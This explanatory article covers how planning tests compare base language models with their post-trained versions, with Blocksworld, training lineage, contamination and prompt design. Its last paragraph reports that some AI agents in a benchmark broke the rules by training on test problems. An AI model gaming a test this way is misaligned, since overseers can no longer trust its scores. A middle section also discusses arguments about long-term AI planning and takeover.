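# Planning and Strategy Tests of Base Language Models Before Post-Training

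## Base models, post-training and planning tasks

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude start as base models, which their developers then train further to answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems. Planning and strategy tests measure whether a model can find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, or choose well against an opponent. Researchers mostly run these tests after the further training, but running them on the base model shows how much of the skill came from learning to predict text.

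### From next-token prediction to an assistant

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network to give the actual next token a higher probability. Developers repeat this over 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*. To generate text, a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

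Nothing in this procedure marks a question as something to answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model correctly continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, and eventually plant-breeding treaties and the calendar for 2009.

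A bare instruction can work worse as a prompt. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a post-trained version of the base model GPT-3. In OpenAI's sample, the prompt is a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and GPT-3 continues with similar requests to explain gravity, relativity and the big bang. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 predicts what pattern the words would belong to on a random webpage. A list of writing exercises is a reasonable prediction, so the sample provides almost no evidence about whether GPT-3 could explain the moon landing.

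Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant or a problem solver. It usually begins with instruction tuning. The developer collects requests paired with good answers and formats them with a chat template, which uses special tokens to mark the system, user and assistant turns. Training continues with the same next-token objective, except that only the answer's tokens count toward the loss. Lambert's book has an exercise that applies this to a small base model, OLMo 2 1B. The model initially rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred training steps it gives short answers and stops. So little training can hardly have taught the model much about the world; it mostly changed which kind of document the model continues.

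Preference tuning follows instruction tuning. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Reinforcement learning then makes answers that the reward model scores highly more likely. This feedback applies to a whole response, whereas instruction tuning works token by token. A model post-trained in these ways to follow requests is called an instruction-tuned model.

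An RL-trained model has gone through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as arithmetic or code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem. The program gives correct attempts a reward of 1 and the rest 0, and the update makes the model more likely to produce what the correct attempts contained. This cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times over the same problems. If no attempt is ever correct, the method has nothing to reinforce, so the outcome depends heavily on the base model's starting skill.

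Researchers disagree about how much post-training adds. In 2022 OpenAI said its procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had and used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Lambert calls this the elicitation view, where elicitation means getting a model to show a skill it already has. He thinks the view holds for light post-training but less well for the heaviest recent recipes. Reinforcement learning for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model, and the share has grown since.

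Testers have an older way to draw an answer out of a base model, the few-shot prompt, which shows one or more solved examples before the new problem. If a page holds five questions, each followed by its answer, and then a sixth question, the likeliest continuation is a sixth answer. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a 2026 lecture, puts the usual number of examples at three to eight or more. (Many recent base models need less of this help, because developers now put questions and answers into mid-training, a late stage of pretraining.)

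### What counts as a planning problem

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests for language models, uses a long-standing definition from automated-planning research. A classical planning problem has an initial state, a goal and a domain. The domain lists the possible actions and the facts that can be true or false. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before it can be taken, and effects, the facts it adds (makes true) or deletes (makes false). If *s* is the set of facts true now, an action is allowed when *s* contains all its preconditions, and it leads to the new state *s′ = (s − deleted facts) ∪ added facts*. A plan is a sequence of allowed actions that leads from the initial state to a state where the goal is true.

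The standard example is Blocksworld, which has coloured blocks on a table and a hand that holds one block at a time. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) defines the action of picking up a block. Its preconditions are that the block is clear (nothing sits on top of it), that it is on the table and that the hand is empty. Afterwards the hand holds the block, and all three preconditions are false. The other three actions are unstacking a clear block from another block, putting a block down on the table, and stacking it on a clear block.

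In an example with three blocks, yellow sits on red, and red and blue are on the table. The goal is a tower with red on blue and blue on yellow.

| Step | Action | Why the rules allow it | Blocks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack yellow from red | Yellow is clear and on red; the hand is empty | Yellow in the hand; red and blue on the table |
| 2 | Put down yellow | The hand holds yellow | All three on the table |
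| 3 | Pick up blue | Blue is clear and on the table; the hand is empty | Blue in the hand; red and yellow on the table |
| 4 | Stack blue on yellow | The hand holds blue; yellow is clear | Blue on yellow; red on the table |
| 5 | Pick up red | Red is clear (since step 1) and on the table; the hand is empty | Red in the hand; blue on yellow |
| 6 | Stack red on blue | The hand holds red; blue is clear | Red on blue on yellow |

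The puzzle is small, but a solver that completes half the goal too early has to undo finished work. Putting blue on yellow straight away takes two actions and buries red under both of them. If the solver instead frees red and puts it on blue first, blue is no longer clear and cannot move. Six actions is also the minimum, since every block has to move and each move takes one action to lift and one to place. An optimal plan reaches the goal with the fewest actions or, where actions have costs, at the lowest cost. A longer plan that reaches the goal is still valid. One worked example in PlanBench counts a six-action plan as a success although four actions would do.

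A task's horizon is the number of dependent steps or rounds it requires, so this problem has a horizon of six. Difficulty tends to rise with the horizon because one illegal action invalidates everything after it. Difficulty also tends to rise with the number of possible states. Three blocks can be arranged on a table in 13 ways, and ten blocks in about 59 million.

### Strategy games

In Blocksworld, only the planner moves the blocks. In a strategy game, such as chess or haggling, the best move depends on what other players do. Suppose a seller and a buyer must each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold out for a good price or give way. The first number in each cell is the seller's payoff and the second is the buyer's.

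| | Buyer holds out | Buyer gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller holds out** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Seller gives way** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

The seller does better to give way and take 1 if the buyer holds out, since the sale is otherwise lost, but to hold out and take 3 instead of 2 if the buyer gives way. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. This table has three. In two of them, one side holds out and the other gives way. In the third, each side holds out half the time, for an average payoff of 1.5 each. Both giving way is not an equilibrium, though it looks fair, because either side could then get 3 by holding out.

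The seller needs to predict how this particular buyer will behave, because the equilibria alone don't tell the seller what to do. A model trained on human writing might be good at such predictions. If the two meet again tomorrow, the horizon is longer than one round, and a reputation for holding out becomes useful.

### What text could teach about planning

Much ordinary writing is structured like a plan. *A Highly Clean Recipe Dataset with Ingredient States Annotation* (2025) treats recipes as the most familiar kind of procedural text, with the finished dish as the goal and the cooking steps as the way to reach it. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) extracted 351,162 procedures from 980,000 tutorial pages in a public web corpus. Each procedure has a goal, an ordered list of steps and any resources the steps require. They kept only procedures of 5 to 15 steps, but the collection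 still spans 14 topics and about 189,000 web domains.

Texts such as recipes and legal guides contain unlabeled preconditions. In one procedure for selling a share in a jointly owned apartment, the seller notifies the co-owners, waits 30 days in case one of them wants to buy, and then sells to an outsider. A plan that skips the wait fails, much like a plan to pick up a block that has another block on top of it. A model will better predict the next line of a recipe or legal guide if it somehow keeps track of what has already happened and what that now permits.

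Game records could teach the same thing more strictly. A written chess game is a list of moves, and whether the twentieth move is legal depends on a position that the record doesn't show. Stories of negotiation in novels, memoirs or forum threads about buying a car include offers, bluffs and the motives behind them, and often the outcome later in the text.

Some caution is needed because manuals print the plan that worked and rarely the ones the writer threw away, so they mostly leave out the search for it. Chang and colleagues separate descriptive procedures, which a model can write out as text, from executable ones, which have to be run to see whether they are correct. A recipe directly teaches a model the descriptive kind but may not teach it the executable kind. A model may also just remember a plan. Valmeekam and colleagues argue that on common-sense tasks it is hard to tell whether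 a model is planning or retrieving an answer from its vast store of knowledge. This is one reason testers like Blocksworld, where the prompt states the rules and a program can check every action.

### The short-episode argument and the reply to it

Reinforcement learning proceeds in episodes. The model acts for a while, receives a reward and starts again. Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world but won't take it over*, explain why long episodes are hard to learn from. If the reward arrives only after *H* steps and every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward falls exponentially with *H*. At a risk of 10% per step, an attempt gets through ten steps about 35% of the time and fifty steps about 0.5% of the time. Barak and Edelman conclude that there will be powerful systems trained on short-term objectives. Their standard example is next-token prediction,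 which scores the model on a single token.

Barak and Edelman mainly question long-term goals, and do not deny that someone could build an AI that makes long-term plans. A model that wrote "blah" without end would score terribly on the first few tokens and almost perfectly from then on, so a system that maximised its total score over a long text might write this way despite the early loss. GPT-3 does not do this, because its training scored each token of human text separately. *long term planning is hard but maybe not super hard*, a short forum piece, makes a version of the argument about skill. It argues that something simpler than long-term planning will usually satisfy short-term feedback, so training finds the simpler thing and stops there. On this view, a model rewarded only on short episodes will not learn long-horizon planning.

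A base model may already have learned long-term planning from human text before it receives any reward. Next-token prediction has the shortest possible episodes, but the people who wrote the text had plans that ran for months or years, and a model that grasps those plans will predict better. A contributor to *The scale problem in AI* makes a similar point about an imaginary system that exists for only 15 minutes at a time. To judge whether a guard called Bob will take a bribe in the next seven minutes, it helps to know that Bob hates his job and means to quit within three months. Short training on top of such knowledge would not need to build planning from nothing. It could make the base model do more reliably what it already does some of the time.

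One of Barak and Edelman's own calculations gives the reply some support. They estimate that a worker takes in about two million tokens a year and that training might cover a trillion, or half a million years of reading and listening (they write five million, apparently by mistake). They use the comparison to argue that training determines most of a model's basic abilities before deployment. If so, the content of the training text matters at least as much as the length of the episodes.

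The reply is incomplete, though, because following Bob's plans is a different skill from making a plan and carrying it through fifty steps without an illegal move. A model could have plenty of the first skill and very little of the second. Researchers have begun to study what pretraining and post-training each contribute to planning. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) examines how a model acquires long-horizon planning in pretraining separately from how reinforcement learning then shapes it. For models that already exist, the nearest equivalent is to give the same problems to a base model and a post-trained model made from it, and compare their scores.

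## Choosing the base model and its post-trained counterpart

Comparing two models measures the effect of post-training only if they differ in nothing else. A base model and a post-trained model made from it form a matched pair. A tester first checks that the post-trained model was made from that base, since otherwise the two are not a pair. The tester then checks what mid-training added to the base, whether the post-trained model was trained on the test task, and whether both sets of weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) are available.

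### Lineage

Names are a poor guide to which base model a post-trained model should be compared with. In early 2026 the American company Arcee AI released three checkpoints, or saved copies, from one training run of a model with about 400 billion parameters. Its blog post *Trinity Large* describes them. Trinity-Large-TrueBase is the model after 10 trillion tokens, Trinity-Large-Base is the model after all 17 trillion, and Trinity-Large-Preview has had light post-training for chat. Two have "base" in their names, but Trinity-Large-Base is the closer match for Preview. Comparing Preview with TrueBase would mix the effect of post-training with that of seven trillion more tokens, which included extra maths and code.

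The names of OpenAI's older models caused more confusion. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, a base model from the later GPT-3.5 series trained on text and code, although the name suggests an instruction-tuned version of davinci, the largest of the original GPT-3 models. Outsiders didn't know this until OpenAI published an index of its models. A gap between davinci and text-davinci-002 on early plan-generation tests could therefore come from different pretraining as easily as from instruction tuning. The similarly named davinci-002 is a base model. According to OpenAI's *davinci-002* documentation, it replaced the GPT-3 base models and was not trained to follow instructions.

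People have also misidentified the post-training method. A forum post attributed text-davinci-002's narrow range of answers to reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* later issued a correction, explaining that OpenAI had used the same human feedback data with a different training method.

The model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, best known for its chess, is instruction-tuned but easy to mistake for a base model. OpenAI's *gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct* page lists it as compatible only with the old Completions interface, where the user sends plain text and the model continues it, as with GPT-3. Microsoft's *Model retirements*, which covers the OpenAI models on its cloud service, directs users of the base model davinci to davinci-002, and users of the instruction-tuned text-babbage-001 to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Another Microsoft page, *gpt-35-turbo-16k*, likens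 the abilities of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to those of text-davinci-003, which is also instruction-tuned.

Looking for models from the same developer narrows the search for a counterpart, and Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) matched 120 pairs this way in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. But one developer can have several base models, as the Trinity and davinci cases show. A technical report or model card that names the exact checkpoint where post-training began is better evidence.

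Testers can also make the post-trained model themselves. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) took Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba, and trained it by reinforcement learning on maths problems, without instruction tuning it first. Testers who do this know which base their post-trained model came from, but that base still reflects whatever Alibaba trained it on.

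### What mid-training adds

*OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes mid-training as continued pretraining on a smaller, higher-quality mixture of data while the learning rate falls, so that each update changes the network less. The model still predicts the next token, and developers generally still call the result a base model, but the mixture can look a lot like post-training data. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the mixture included 17 billion tokens from FLAN, a collection of instructions with answers.

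The institute published the complete recipe for the successor, so readers can see what training a "base" model has had. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) pretrained the smaller of two models on 5.9 trillion tokens, then mid-trained it on 100 billion. About 32% of the mid-training tokens came from web pages and PDFs, 20% were code, 19% synthetic maths and 14% synthetic questions with answers. Another 6% were instruction data, and 8% were thinking traces, the step-by-step reasoning that some post-trained models write before an answer.

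The thinking traces matter most for planning tests. Ettinger and colleagues had two of OpenAI's post-trained models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, write traces for tasks that exercise goal management, backtracking and backward chaining (working from the goal towards the start). Other traces in the mixture cover puzzles. Since o4-mini was trained with reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 Base may have learned to plan partly by imitating an RL-trained model. A good Blocksworld score from Olmo 3 Base would therefore be weak evidence that models can learn planning from ordinary human text.

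The scores after each stage show how much can change before post-training starts. The last stage trains the model to handle longer texts, and two thirds of its data come from the mid-training mixture.

| Olmo 3 checkpoint | Maths | Code | Science multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, after pretraining | 23.5 | 19.8 | 64.0 |
| 7B, after mid-training | 59.8 | 31.9 | 67.2 |
| 7B, after long-text training | 54.4 | 30.6 | 66.4 |
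| 32B, after pretraining | 48.4 | 29.8 | 72.3 |
| 32B, after mid-training | 69.7 | 39.7 | 75.6 |
| 32B, after long-text training | 61.4 | 39.7 | 74.3 |

The smaller model's maths score more than doubled in mid-training, while its science score rose by about three points. Instruction data and thinking traces probably account for only part of the maths gain. Ettinger and colleagues tested an earlier version of the mixture with and without them, using the same total number of tokens. Including them raised the maths score from 43.1 to 48.7 and every other category by one to three points. Much of the rest of the maths gain presumably came from the synthetic maths problems.

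A tester who wants a base model without this material could use the Olmo 3 checkpoint from before mid-training, since the institute released all of its intermediate checkpoints. Another option is TrueBase, which Arcee AI released for this purpose. "Most 'base' releases have some instruction data baked in," the company wrote in its blog post. The model card, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, lists no instruction data and no learning-rate decay. The model still solves 80% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, when the prompt includes eight solved examples. By contrast, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base* card describes a model that has been through mid-training.

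Even TrueBase learned partly from synthetic text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data, prepared for a mixture of 20 trillion. Much of it is web text that language models rewrote, in some cases as questions with answers. All phases of training drew on the same kinds of data, so TrueBase very likely saw such pairs too, even though it is described as having no instruction data.

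### Signs of assistant-style data

Most developers publish far less about their training data, so a tester often has to infer what it contained from the model's behaviour. The simplest test is to ask a bare question, like the moon-landing request that GPT-3 continued with more requests. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 competition maths questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response answered the question or just continued the text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and Liu and colleagues called it "a nearly pure base model."

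They then tried four prompt formats on two Qwen2.5 models specialised in maths. The R1 template describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks before answering. The Qwen template is the developer's own chat template, with an instruction to reason step by step. Scores are percentages averaged over five maths tests.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four solved examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
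| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |

Both Qwen2.5 models did far better without solved examples, even though such examples are meant to help a base model. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained the models on questions joined directly to their answers, so a question alone resembles the start of a training document. If so, reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 starts from something close to an instruction-tuned model.

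Alibaba's technical report for Qwen2.5, cited in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025), supports part of this. It lists question-answer pairs written by instruction-tuned Qwen2 models among the pretraining data. We can only guess at the exact format of those pairs. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) also attributes the instruction-following of Qwen2.5 base models to synthetic pretraining data, and warns that these models may not represent base models in general. This is a problem for the field because many experiments on reinforcement learning from a base model used Qwen2.5.

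Another sign is that the model follows formatting requests. Qwen2.5 base models, for example, put the final answer in a box when prompted to, even without examples. A third sign is that the model continues plain text with chat markers, the special tokens of a chat template. Ettinger and colleagues produced this effect deliberately by including chat markers in a small mid-training run. The model then wrote them constantly, and its GSM8K score fell from 49 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. With ordinary words in place of the special tokens, the score was 46.

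The prompt for this probe should contain no markers, since a model may copy a format it has just read. Output without markers is also only weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on instruction data. Olmo 3 Base was trained on billions of tokens of such data, but Ettinger and colleagues, after their experiment, separated the turns with blank lines instead of markers, so this data would leave no markers in the model's output.

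### Practice on the test task

Post-training can include the test problems or close copies of them, which is contamination. A model that has instead practised thousands of different Blocksworld problems isn't contaminated in this sense, but its lead over the base model may show only the effect of practising Blocksworld. To find out whether post-training brings out a general planning skill, a tester needs a task the model hasn't practised.

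Zhang and colleagues did the training themselves, so they could control the training data and the choice of checkpoint. Their tests included problems from the 2022 and 2023 editions of AIME, an American maths competition, so they first removed duplicates of those problems from the training set. They then picked the final checkpoint by its score on separate problems. Outsiders usually can't check how a commercial model's developer handled either the duplicates or the checkpoint.

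The base model can be contaminated too. Ettinger and colleagues found complete test or validation sets in existing collections such as FLAN. When they removed the matches, scores fell substantially on some tests and barely moved on others. GSM8K scores rose, possibly because the leaked copies had a different format from the test. A tester who finds a leak therefore still doesn't know how much it inflated the score. The filter Ettinger and colleagues used covered only the tests in their own suite, so anyone using a different planning test would have to search the data again, which is at least possible with Olmo 3.

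Subtracting the base model's score from its post-trained counterpart's may not cancel out contamination in the shared base, because reinforcement learning can make a model better at retrieving what it already remembers. Ettinger and colleagues point to work in which the mid-training data contained the test, and spurious rewards raised scores as effectively as true ones. The gain from spurious rewards can't have come from learning what the rewards were meant to teach.

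### Access to the weights

A tester who has the weights of both models can run them under identical settings and read the probability of every possible next token. The owner of a hosted model may hide those probabilities and can withdraw the model, after which nobody can repeat a test on it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for davinci-002, the smaller babbage-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The suggested replacements, gpt-5-mini and gpt-4.1-mini, are both post-trained.

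The laboratories with the strongest models rarely release the base versions, and davinci-002's training data ends in September 2021. Some open releases also lack a base version. Alibaba, for example, published the post-trained Qwen 3 32B without its base. Large open base models such as DeepSeek-V3-Base need expensive hardware, so many experiments use models with a few billion parameters.

Public evidence about base models comes mostly from small or old ones. If a model with 4 billion parameters fails at a fifty-step plan, a much larger base model might succeed. A small model's success is more informative than its failure, provided that mid-training or contamination doesn't explain it.

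### A worked example

Suppose a tester wants to use Blocksworld to compare Olmo 3 7B Base with Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero Math, a version that Ettinger and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning on maths.

| Check | What the documentation shows | Consequence for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | Reinforcement learning started directly from Olmo 3 Base | The two models are a matched pair |
| Mid-training | About 6% instruction data and 8% thinking traces, some of them on puzzles | The base score reflects more than ordinary text, so the tester should also run the checkpoint from before mid-training |
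| Practice on the task | The rewards were for maths, and the developers removed overlaps between the reward problems and the earlier training data | A gain on Blocksworld would be transfer from maths, but the tester should still search the earlier data for Blocksworld problems |
| Weights | Both models are public, along with the training data and intermediate checkpoints | Anyone can repeat the test, though a low score from a 7B model is weak evidence about larger ones |

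## Writing a prompt that a base model can answer

A base model continues documents, so a planning prompt has to look like a document whose next lines would be a correct plan. The prompt below uses the three-block problem in which yellow sits on red and blue stands beside them. It contains the rules and one solved problem, and ends where the new plan should begin.

```
Blocks stand on a table or on other blocks. One hand moves them.
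A block is clear if nothing is on it and the hand is not holding it.

Actions
pick up X. Needs: X clear, X on the table, hand empty. Result: hand holds X.
put down X. Needs: hand holds X. Result: X on the table, hand empty.
unstack X from Y. Needs: X clear, X on Y, hand empty. Result: hand holds X.
stack X on Y. Needs: hand holds X, Y clear. Result: X on Y, hand empty.

Problem
Start: black on the table, white on black, green on white, hand empty.
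Goal: white on green, black on white.
Plan:
unstack green from white
put down green
unstack white from black
stack white on green
pick up black
stack black on white
END

Problem
Start: red on the table, yellow on red, blue on the table, hand empty.
Goal: blue on yellow, red on blue.
Plan:
```

The layout follows PlanBench (Valmeekam et al.), which also puts the rules first, writes one action per line and closes the example plan with a tag. A good continuation is six action lines and then END. The checking program cuts the text at END, turns each line into an action and runs the actions from the start state.

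### Sound plans that score zero

A base model can solve the problem and still get no credit. In this output the plan is correct, but the end tag is missing:

```
unstack yellow from red
put down yellow
pick up blue
stack blue on yellow
pick up red
stack red on blue

The tower is now finished.
```

If a model omits the END tag, a program that searches for it finds no plan. PlanBench marks an answer as wrong if the program can't extract a plan from it. Valmeekam and colleagues left such answers out of the count in their earlier tests of GPT-3 and other models. Suppose a model answers 100 problems, omits the tag on 40 and gets 15 of the other 60 right. It scores 15% under PlanBench's rule and 25% under the earlier one.

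Or the model may write the tag and keep going:

```
stack red on blue
END

Problem
Start: green on the table, red on green, hand empty.
Goal: green on red.
Plan:
unstack red from green
```

This is a sensible prediction, because a page with two solved problems probably has a third. But if the program collects every action line in the output, the seventh action is to unstack red from a green block that doesn't exist, and the plan fails. Stopping generation at the first END fixes this. Post-trained models need this less because their training covered when to stop.

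The model may also use action names that the program doesn't know:

```
take yellow off red
place yellow on the table
lift blue
```

A person would accept these lines. PlanBench's program either matches each line to a template or treats the verb as the action and the nouns as the blocks, and "take" isn't one of the four actions. Listing the exact wording in the prompt prevents most of these mismatches. A tester can also add synonyms to the program, preferably before seeing either model's scores.

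Reading a few dozen raw outputs from each model will usually show whether any of this is happening. It can also rule out format as the cause of a low score. Li, Chen and Varakantham (2024), in *Unlocking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models with Maximum Diversity Fine-tuning*, looked at why GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3-8b did so badly on Blocksworld and concluded that the models had followed the template but written wrong plans.

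### What each choice does

Most of the evidence on how to write planning prompts comes from post-trained models, so it is only a rough guide for base models. Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, varied the number of solved examples in the prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 35% of their Blocksworld problems with one example and about 48% with 40, but adding more examples beyond that either didn't help or lowered its score. GPT-4 Turbo solved almost none with one example and 43% with 200.

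GPT-4 Turbo's poor start was probably due in large part to the prompt. It solved 49% of PlanBench's three-block problems with PlanBench's own wording and again one example, though the problems also differed, since Bohnet and colleagues' own set goes up to seven blocks. They found that prompts with a single example need careful wording, while prompts with several are more robust. Two or three examples are therefore a reasonable start for a base model. Using none is also worth trying, because some Qwen2.5 base models did best on maths with the question alone.

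Examples can be easier than the test problems. Bohnet and colleagues gave 70 examples to Gemini 1.5 Pro and tested it on problems with eight or nine blocks. It solved 36% of them when the examples had three to seven blocks, and 18% when the examples had eight or nine. A bigger worry than difficulty is an example whose solution has the same sequence of actions as the answer, because the model can copy it.

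A chat template can greatly lower a base model's score. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents can post-train four small base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and also scores those models before post-training. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base models averaged 20.4% with a chat template and 45.0% in plain text. Both prompts contained solved examples, so the template is the most likely cause of the difference, although the sampling settings may also have differed.

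*TrainExplorer* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, reports GSM8K scores of 21% for one of these models, Qwen3-4B-Base, and 82% for Alibaba's official post-trained version. Rank and colleagues measured 74% for the same base model with a plain-text prompt. Most of the apparent 61-point benefit of post-training therefore disappears when the base model gets a suitable prompt.

A score below chance is an even clearer sign of a problem with the prompt. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, random guessing would get 25%, but the base models averaged 8.5% with the chat template and no examples. Ignorance of science can't explain a score that low, so the models must often have failed to answer in the required form.

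Another choice is whether to leave room for written reasoning. *Thinking Forward and Backward* (2024) reports that models given PlanBench's original prompt often mistook the initial state. Its remedy was to have the model first restate the position briefly and then write out the intermediate positions while planning. A base model may not do this on request, so the example should show it:

```
Start in short: green on white on black
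unstack green from white | white on black, holding green
put down green | white on black, green
```

If the prompt has the model write out the state after each action, the model can read the current position instead of working it out from all the earlier actions. But allowing this intermediate writing also changes what the test measures. An RL-trained model may write pages of reasoning unprompted, so if the base model's prompt leads straight to the actions, the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of having space to think. Both models should get the same space to reason and the same length limit. Reasoning in steps doesn't always help much. Li and colleagues cite an earlier Blocksworld result in which step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4's score only from 34.6% to 35.6%.

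The output format should be one that plausibly appeared in the base model's training data. For chess this can be a bare list of moves, which is how people record games. The choice is less obvious for Blocksworld. With one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 30% of PlanBench's three-block problems in English and 60% in PDDL, the formal notation of automated-planning research. Bohnet and colleagues also dropped the explanations of the actions from their own prompts and asked more specifically for a plain-text plan, so the notation may not account for the whole gain.

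Small details in a prompt can affect a base model's results. On puzzles, supplying the first word of the answer can recover part of the gain from reinforcement learning. In negotiation games, removing structured formatting lowers decision-token mass (the share of next-token probability on permitted answers such as "accept").

### When the prompt decides which model wins

A change of prompt can shrink or reverse the gap between a base model and its tuned version. The best evidence comes from mathematics and general language tests, not from planning. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) covers mathematics and clinical calculations. It compares eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions, from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. Each model had 20 attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved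 if any attempt was right (pass@20). These are some of the results on GSM8K, in per cent:

| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| Llama 3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |

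Without examples in the prompt, the base model scored higher than its instruction-tuned counterpart in seven of the eight pairs, by as much as 32.67 points for Llama 3 70B. With eight examples, the base model scored higher in four pairs and the instruction-tuned model in the other four, and no gap exceeded eight points. Munjal and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model depend more on examples to bring out its reasoning.

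Much of the gap between the base and tuned models could instead come from differences in how they were tested. For each base model, Munjal and colleagues took the 20 most likely first tokens and continued each one separately, which gave 20 different openings. A small language model then extracted the answer from each continuation. The tuned models had to reply in JSON, a strict data format, and sampled with so little randomness (a temperature of 0.05) that their 20 attempts were probably nearly identical.

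Something other than maths seems to have been holding the tuned models back. In the table, the tuned Qwen3 14B scored 67% without examples, while the tuned Qwen3 0.6B scored 85%. The larger model has over 20 times as many parameters, so it is unlikely to be worse at school arithmetic.

İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, blended the weights of 18 matched pairs of base and tuned models and tested the blends on 21 general language tasks, such as classifying text and answering questions about a passage. Each blend is *B + λ(T − B)*, where *B* is the base weights and *T* the tuned weights, so λ = 0 gives the base model and λ = 1 the fully tuned one. They varied λ between 0 and 1 in steps of one eighth and used few-shot prompts throughout.

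For all 18 pairs, the best score came at some λ below 1, so weaker instruction tuning helped. The gains were small, at most 2.5 points over the better of the two original models, and the blends with the best few-shot scores were worse at following instructions. The original base model beat its tuned counterpart in nine pairs and lost in the other nine. İrsoy and colleagues point out that tuning encourages long, conversational replies, which are a problem when a program needs a short, exact answer. A plain few-shot prompt can therefore slightly favour the base model.

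On Blocksworld, Li and colleagues found that models did better with one example in the prompt before fine-tuning and with none after it, though they give no figures for this. The fine-tuning was on Blocksworld plans, and a model trained on hundreds of solved problems gains little from one more in the prompt. Ordinary instruction tuning is very different, so we can't infer from this finding which prompt suits a general chat model.

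### Light fine-tuning as a repair

If prompting can't get a base model to answer in the right form, a short round of training might. The effect can be large in function calling, where the model reads a request and the description of a software function, then must write a call to that function with exactly the right values. In PostTrainBench, an AI agent had up to ten hours on one GPU to fine-tune each base model for a given test. The table shows average scores in per cent over the four base models, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent.

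| Test | Base, chat template | Base, few-shot plain text | After the agent's fine-tuning | Official tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |

A few hours of training closed nearly nine tenths of the gap to the official models on function calling, while examples in the prompt closed almost none of it. The same amount of effort closed about an eighth of the gap on competition maths. This would make sense if the base models could already work out most of the right function and values but not the required syntax, while hard maths needs skills that a short training run doesn't supply. Rank and colleagues also say that untrained base models often fail because of the answer's format rather than a lack of knowledge. More recently, *TrainExplorer*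 reports that fine-tuning by GPT-5.6 Sol raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 0 to 93.5% on function calling, compared with 84% for the official version.

However, these agents were each training a model for the test, so they could have taught it the skill along with the syntax. Some broke the rules by training on test problems. Runs that the benchmark's automated judge flagged for this received the untrained model's score, but the judge may have missed some.

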